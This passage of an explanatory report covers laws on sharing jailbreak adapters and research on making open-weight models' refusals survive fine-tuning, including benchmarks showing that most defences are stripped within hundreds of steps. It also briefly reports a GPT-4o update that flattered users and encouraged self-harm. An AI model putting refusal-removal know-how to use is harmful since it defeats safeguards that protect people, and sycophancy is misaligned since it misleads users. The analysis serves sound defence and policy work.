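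A separate offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools for making fake intimate images of people. It uses the same definition of "thing", so it also covers adapters, but it applies only to making or supplying them, not possessing them. The maximum sentence is three years.

The test is whether a reasonable person would think someone made or supplied the tool for that use, so an uploader couldn't avoid the law just by writing "for research only" on the page of an adapter that is plainly for undressing an actress. Someone accused of this offence has a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without consent. A website could ask for proof of consent, but someone who publishes an adapter loses control of it and may struggle to use this defence.

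The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban providers from putting an AI system on the market if it is intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". These rules have applied since 2 December 2026. Systems already on the market are not exempt, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. Members of the public can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*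 (2026).

It is doubtful whether these bans cover an adapter file by itself. According to a passage of the AI Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" because they need further parts such as a user interface, and an adapter is only part of a model. A website that combines an adapter with its base model and lets visitors upload photographs is clearly a system. Someone who does the same thing privately probably falls outside the ban on use, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Ordinary criminal law may still apply to the images.

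Developers of open-weight image generators may need to know whether loading an adapter that defeats their safeguards counts as a "significant" technical modification. Loading one takes seconds, although training it may take skill. Under the regulation, a developer's response to reported misuse should be reasonable for the type of release, such as open source. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

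### What about text?

None of these bans covers a language model that only writes text, so they don't apply to an adapter that makes such a model explain how to build a weapon, write malware or produce a sexual story about a child.

The closest British equivalents are older laws against criminals' tools. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending it to be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article intending it to be used for fraud, or knowing that it is designed for fraud. Both Acts count electronic data as an article, so an adapter can qualify.

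| Law | Can it cover an adapter file? | Can it cover text models? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Yes | No | Passed, with no start date |
| UK offence on intimate image generators | Yes | No | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| EU bans on AI systems for abusive images | Doubtful, unless it is part of a system | No | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| UK offences on articles for hacking or fraud | Yes, with proof of intent, knowledge or belief | Yes | In force for many years |

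Selling an adapter on a crime forum as a tool for scams would probably be an offence, but publishing one described only as "uncensored" probably wouldn't be, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove what the publisher intended or believed.

The Crime and Policing Act is also set to bring AI chatbots under Britain's rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). This might affect a company that offers a chatbot with its safeguards removed, but it is unlikely to affect someone who only shares the adapter file.

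### When is the hub liable?

A hub that stores users' files generally has legal protection until it learns that a particular file is illegal. Both British offences exempt a host that didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removed it on finding out. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule. Under that Act, a sufficiently clear complaint can count as knowledge, but the host has no general duty to search for illegal files. The AI Act's duties don't fall on the hub, because the Commission treats whoever develops and uploads a model as its provider.

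A complaint about a jailbreak adapter for a language model usually creates no duty to delete it, since sharing the file isn't illegal, but the hub can still act under its own rules. In the EU, the legal distinction between AI models and AI systems may also weaken complaints about image adapters. If the ban on abusive AI systems doesn't cover the file itself, the person complaining would need another law that does.

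A hub's protection is less certain when it runs a model on its own machines, because hosting rules protect services that store what users provide, and a hub that produces a new image for a visitor is doing more than that. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covered the AI Forensics audit of such image tools. When the ban took effect, the first steps the Commission announced were to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, rather than model hubs, how they were dealing with nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times.

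In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users upload. Someone harmed with the help of an uploaded adapter would therefore probably lose a lawsuit against the hub. Section 230 doesn't protect against federal criminal charges or copyright claims, so Meta could put more legal pressure on a hub than a victim could. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover the files that people use to make them.

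### Congress after the demonstration

In late April 2026, the counterterrorism centre NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how available such software was "on kind of the black market", according to WXXI News. Most of it is in fact free on public websites, where sharing it is apparently legal. Congress does not seem to have passed any law on safety-removed models since then.

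A federal ban would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to defend on this ground, since people don't read them to learn their author's ideas. A court might still be suspicious of a law against models that discuss forbidden subjects. It would probably accept a law more readily if the offence required intent to help with a crime.

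### Should it be illegal to share them?

The best reason for banning publication is that it is often the last step anyone else can see. A ban would also turn a complaint to a hub into a legal demand. It could deter the few accounts that repackage most of these models and the businesses that build applications on them, even if it didn't deter every hobbyist.

The EU's ban on nudification tools has a similar logic. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design it, said he would rather ban the technology than reprimand platforms. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, expects the ban to make abusive images harder to create and to make large companies think more about safeguards, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The same article expresses doubt about how well the authorities can enforce the ban against platforms outside the EU. A ban on language models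 with their safeguards removed would have the same weakness.

Opponents can also argue that a ban would mostly burden people who obey it, since criminals could still remove a model's refusals at home. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available if hubs deleted abliterated models.

Any ban would also need a workable definition. A ban on models that don't refuse harmful requests would cover raw pretrained networks and medical adapters that lost their refusals by accident. If lawmakers instead banned the deliberate removal of refusals, the law would apply to safety researchers and people who only wanted frank answers about politics. An offence limited to tools made for crime would avoid both problems but leave most "uncensored" models legal.

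AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) addresses a similar problem with image generators. The organisation opposed making companies liable for every conceivable use of a product and wanted to ban only systems that allow abusive images without reasonable safeguards. That test suits image generators, which can block abusive requests and still be useful for everything else. It works badly for jailbreak adapters because they are made to remove safeguards, so every one would fail, whatever its users wanted it for.

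For most of today's open-weight models, an offence that requires a criminal purpose is easier to justify than a general ban, because there is still little evidence of serious harm from the models and they have many lawful uses. The case for a wider ban is stronger for models that could give real help with a weapon or a major cyberattack. Lawmakers could ban the public release of safety-removed versions of only those models and let vetted researchers get them on request. They would have to define these models by tested abilities, because a limit based on the computing power used in training would miss smaller models as they improve.

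## Can a model be released so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Developers don't yet have a reliable way to publish a model whose refusals survive a determined attempt to remove them. Researchers have tested about a dozen versions of defences against such attempts with *TamperBench*, and none withstood full-strength fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better, at least in biology, because a jailbreak adapter can make a model willing to answer but can't easily supply facts the model never learned. A developer can also test a model before release by fine-tuning it for harm, and withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous.

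### Honest users and attackers

Many published defences are meant to help honest users specialise a model without losing its refusals, and they don't stop someone who wants to remove those refusals.

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) studied why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful requests and their refusals from the internal signals of a Llama 2 chat model. After ordinary LoRA training, the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer, which suggests the training disturbed the signals that refusals depend on.

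Their remedy adds a fixed matrix, C, to the adapter. Leaving out a term for the adapter's starting values, the new weights are:

W′ = W + CBA, where C = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The columns of U are the strongest directions in a layer's output when the model handles harmful requests, and the team calculates them from about 300 examples. Multiplying by C removes any part of the adapter's correction that lies along those directions. The user then trains A and B almost as usual.

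*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the adapter after training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of a model without safety training, usually the pretrained one, from those of the safety-trained release to find roughly which directions safety training moved them. If the adapter's change to a layer points too far from those directions, the method replaces it with its projection onto them, which keeps only the part of the change that lies along them. Llama 2 needed this correction in about 11% of its layers, and Llama 3 8B in up to 35%.

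The team trained an adapter on 100 harmful examples and then corrected every layer. GPT-4 rated the resulting Llama 2 model at about 1.06 for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. But the maker of a jailbreak adapter can skip the correction, or train an ordinary LoRA adapter instead of using SaLoRA. A company that fine-tunes hosted models for its customers could apply either method to every job, but nobody has that control over an open-weight model.

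Arazzi and colleagues offer software, NeWTral, for repairing downloaded adapters that were trained carelessly. It learns to turn unsafe adapters into safe ones by studying pairs of adapters, one trained with safety examples and one without. It cut the average attack success rate from 70% to 13% while keeping 88% of the adapters' professional knowledge, and the effect held for 12 of 14 adapters from a public hub. Each base model requires a separately trained version of NeWTral, but after that a user needs no training data.

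The researchers argue that Safe LoRA and similar methods fall short because a single correction can't suit every adapter. Their comparison may be unfair to those methods, since it used raw pretrained models, which have no refusals for a correction to preserve. In any case, a hospital might run NeWTral on a medical adapter, but someone who downloaded a jailbreak adapter would not. The researchers also don't claim that NeWTral works on adapters whose publishers designed them to resist it.

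### Training against simulated attacks

A defence against attackers has to be in the weights before anyone downloads them. In tamper-resistant training, the developer plays the attacker over and over. The software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model towards harmful answers and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise:

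ordinary(θ) + λ × average[harm(θₐ)]

Here ordinary(θ) is the model's error on useful tasks, θₐ stands for the weights after simulated attack a, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Normal safety training measures harm only at θ, so it can produce a model that behaves well but stops doing so after a few steps of fine-tuning.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied this idea to both refusals and knowledge about weapons in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They reported that their method, TAR, was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), they found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent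 and less capable in unrelated areas.

This gap between developers' tests and outside tests is common. Researchers often measure resistance in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model sees a small batch of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other people attack the same kinds of defences, the best hold for several hundred steps and many fail within dozens. One likely reason is that each method trains the model against a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different kind.

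*TamperBench* tested defences the same way. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other teams had hardened and published.

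The published TAR model did best of those five. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B, but before any attack it got only about 18% on the exam, while the ordinary model got about 45%. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose to download such a weak model, and anyone who wanted a model to misuse could pick a better one.

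The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models still became harmful after an attack. Most of the others barely changed how harmful the models ended up. The researchers had used the inventors' recommended settings, which may not suit every model, so they then searched for better settings for two of the defences. After full-strength LoRA training, all the tuned versions still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness.

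The tuned defences did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. A defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of one Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama 3 model only from 0.56 to 0.41. An attacker has no reason to stop at 2%, but an honest user might unknowingly have a few harmful examples in a large dataset. Booster may therefore be useful against accidents, even though it fails against attacks.

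Even a defence that withstood ten times as many steps of fine-tuning might not deter many attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Adapters make this worse, because only the person who makes the file has to overcome the defence. Suppose a defence raised the cost of removing a model's refusals from $2.50 to $2,500. If 1,000 people used the resulting adapter, the cost would still average $2.50 per person. A defence for open-weight models therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to share an adapter, not just the average user.

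### Leaving the knowledge out

Dombrowski and colleagues use a formula for dangerous capability in which refusals reduce only a model's willingness to answer, which an adapter can restore. Filtering the training data is meant to reduce the model's accuracy on dangerous subjects. If the training data contained nothing about a subject, an adapter has to teach the model that subject as well as remove its refusals.

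O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models from scratch on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological threats. The filtering had up to two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and stayed in the training data. When the second stage was used, a small language model classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove.

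The stricter version of the filter skipped this second check and removed every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage, which uses more specialised text. The milder version used the second check in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

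The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To measure what the models had learned, it used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that is close to the dangerous kind. Many of these questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format that never shows the model the options side by side.

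The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the subject than a model trained on unfiltered data, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, using LoRA in half of the runs. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly disabled the defences added after training.

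The table compares these results with those for refusals. The rows measure different things, so a filtered model's result of 10,000 fine-tuning steps doesn't mean its refusals would last that long.

| Defence | Amount of fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and "unlearning" of knowledge | Dozens of steps | Often undone |
| Best defences added after training, in outside tests | Several hundred steps | About the limit of their resistance |
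| Booster on Qwen3 8B | At most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples | Harmfulness of 0.07 instead of 0.56 |
| Booster on Qwen3 8B | Full-strength LoRA training | Harmfulness of at least 0.82 |
| Filtered biology data in a 6.9B model | 10,000 steps | Knowledge largely stayed out |

The 10,000-step attack took little computing, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the training text to be the main obstacle. The biology text came from datasets and tests that cost their creators over $200,000, even though that material is fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material could be harder, and a group with the experts to do it has less need of the model.

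But once somebody has collected the material and trained an adapter on it, other people can use the file without any expertise. It is unclear from the experiment how good the training text would have to be, or whether a file as small as a typical jailbreak adapter could hold enough new knowledge to be useful.

### What filtering can't remove

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering, and the filtered models did well. A second defence, called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on chosen subjects, made it harder for the models to use the text. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

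This weakness may be less serious than it sounds, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But a model with web search might find and combine papers that a beginner wouldn't understand. A model that doesn't know a subject may search badly, though, since human experts search better than beginners. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this directly in large models.

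Filtering training data has also done little to make refusals last. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and generally harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or going along with a request. If they are right, filtering won't prevent misuses that take little specialist knowledge, such as writing scam messages.

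Some dangerous knowledge is also too useful to remove. Defenders often need to test a computer system with the same code that attackers use, and a model that has read nothing about software vulnerabilities would be a poor assistant for programmers. The biology filter also discarded many harmless documents. The team's benchmarks showed no harm from this, but a biologist might notice gaps that the tests don't cover. Casper and colleagues conclude in their review that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more lasting protection than filtering out a narrow topic, which makes the loss to honest users harder to avoid.

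The results may not carry over to stronger models either. O'Brien's models were small and less capable than other open-weight models of their size. OpenAI used milder measures for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. It filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained on the full biology datasets. The two did about equally well in biology.

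That comparison is weak evidence against filtering, because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from and the two models may have differed in other ways. It does suggest that a developer has to remove nearly all the relevant text for filtering to work, and must test whether it did. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering but don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

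They also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones by adding thousands of deliberately wrong biology documents to the final stage of training. This was no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Testing the worst case before release

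Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer who tests only the original model learns little about what people will be able to do with it. The developer can instead assume that someone will remove the refusals, and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, as that attacker might.

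The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which goes well beyond what a typical jailbreak adapter does.

OpenAI judged the results against a threshold it calls High. In biology, a model reaches this level if it meaningfully helps beginners create known biological threats. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its reasoning model o3, which it had already placed below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek open-weight model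 with web access.

Training made less difference in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. In simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack, it never succeeded without hints. The researchers blamed general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon, more than a lack of hacking knowledge. Repeated attempts helped with the puzzles, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code in private, but probably not on a live system, where someone might notice.

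According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI published the weights. A jailbreak adapter for gpt-oss therefore shouldn't reveal a danger that OpenAI hadn't considered, provided that OpenAI's own attack was as strong as a real one could be.

The researchers doubt that it was quite that strong. They had little training data for some skills, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The test also measured what was possible in August 2025. Better fine-tuning methods or tools could later produce a more capable model from the same weights.

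Part of the case for release was that other open-weight models were already nearly as capable. This comparison probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, because the team did not fine-tune the other models for harm. The argument also becomes dangerous if every developer uses it, because each release may add only a little capability while a series of them takes open-weight models past a level that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

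Other developers seem to have been slow to follow. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful uses. Their review first appeared in 2025, so it may not reflect the newest models. A smaller developer may not be able to afford a test like OpenAI's, but it could use *TamperBench*'s public software to measure how easily its model's refusals can be removed.

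### Releasing in stages, or not at all

If a model fails such a test, the developer can delay or withhold the weights. In a staged release, a small group of testers or customers first uses the model on the developer's servers. The developer watches for unexpected uses, improves the safeguards and then decides whether to publish the weights. When users found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered them and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for the larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

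Casper and colleagues describe some technical options between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer can give users most of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody can run the whole model without permission. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It is unknown how much of a large model a developer would have to keep back to prevent reconstruction.

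Another option is to lock a model to approved hardware, but few people own any. A third is to publish the weights in encrypted form and let the developer encrypt each request. Current methods for this only work on models with tens of millions of parameters, while even the smaller Llama 3 has 8 billion.

All these arrangements stop protecting the model once the full weights are released. The delay is useful mainly because, in the meantime, a developer may discover a danger that its tests missed, and defenders gain time to fix vulnerabilities.

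Withholding the weights prevents jailbreak adapters, but it also prevents much safety research. Arditi's team could find the direction that controls refusal only because it could examine and change the models' internal signals. After DeepSeek published R1, outsiders could study a reasoning model close to the best hosted ones. Researchers using a hosted model can see its answers and sometimes fine-tune it, but they can rarely look inside. If access requires the developer's approval, the developer also decides who may check its claims. Withholding weights also makes people who cannot afford to train their own models more dependent on the few companies that can.

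A developer can reduce this drawback by giving vetted researchers the weights under an agreement, though each additional copy makes a leak more likely. It can also publish a weaker model built in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models but withheld the dangerous text they had removed, so other researchers can study how missing knowledge affects a model without gaining access to a highly capable model. Experiments on a model of that size can't establish how well the same filter would work on a much larger one, and the researchers who most need to know that would still have to ask the developer for access.
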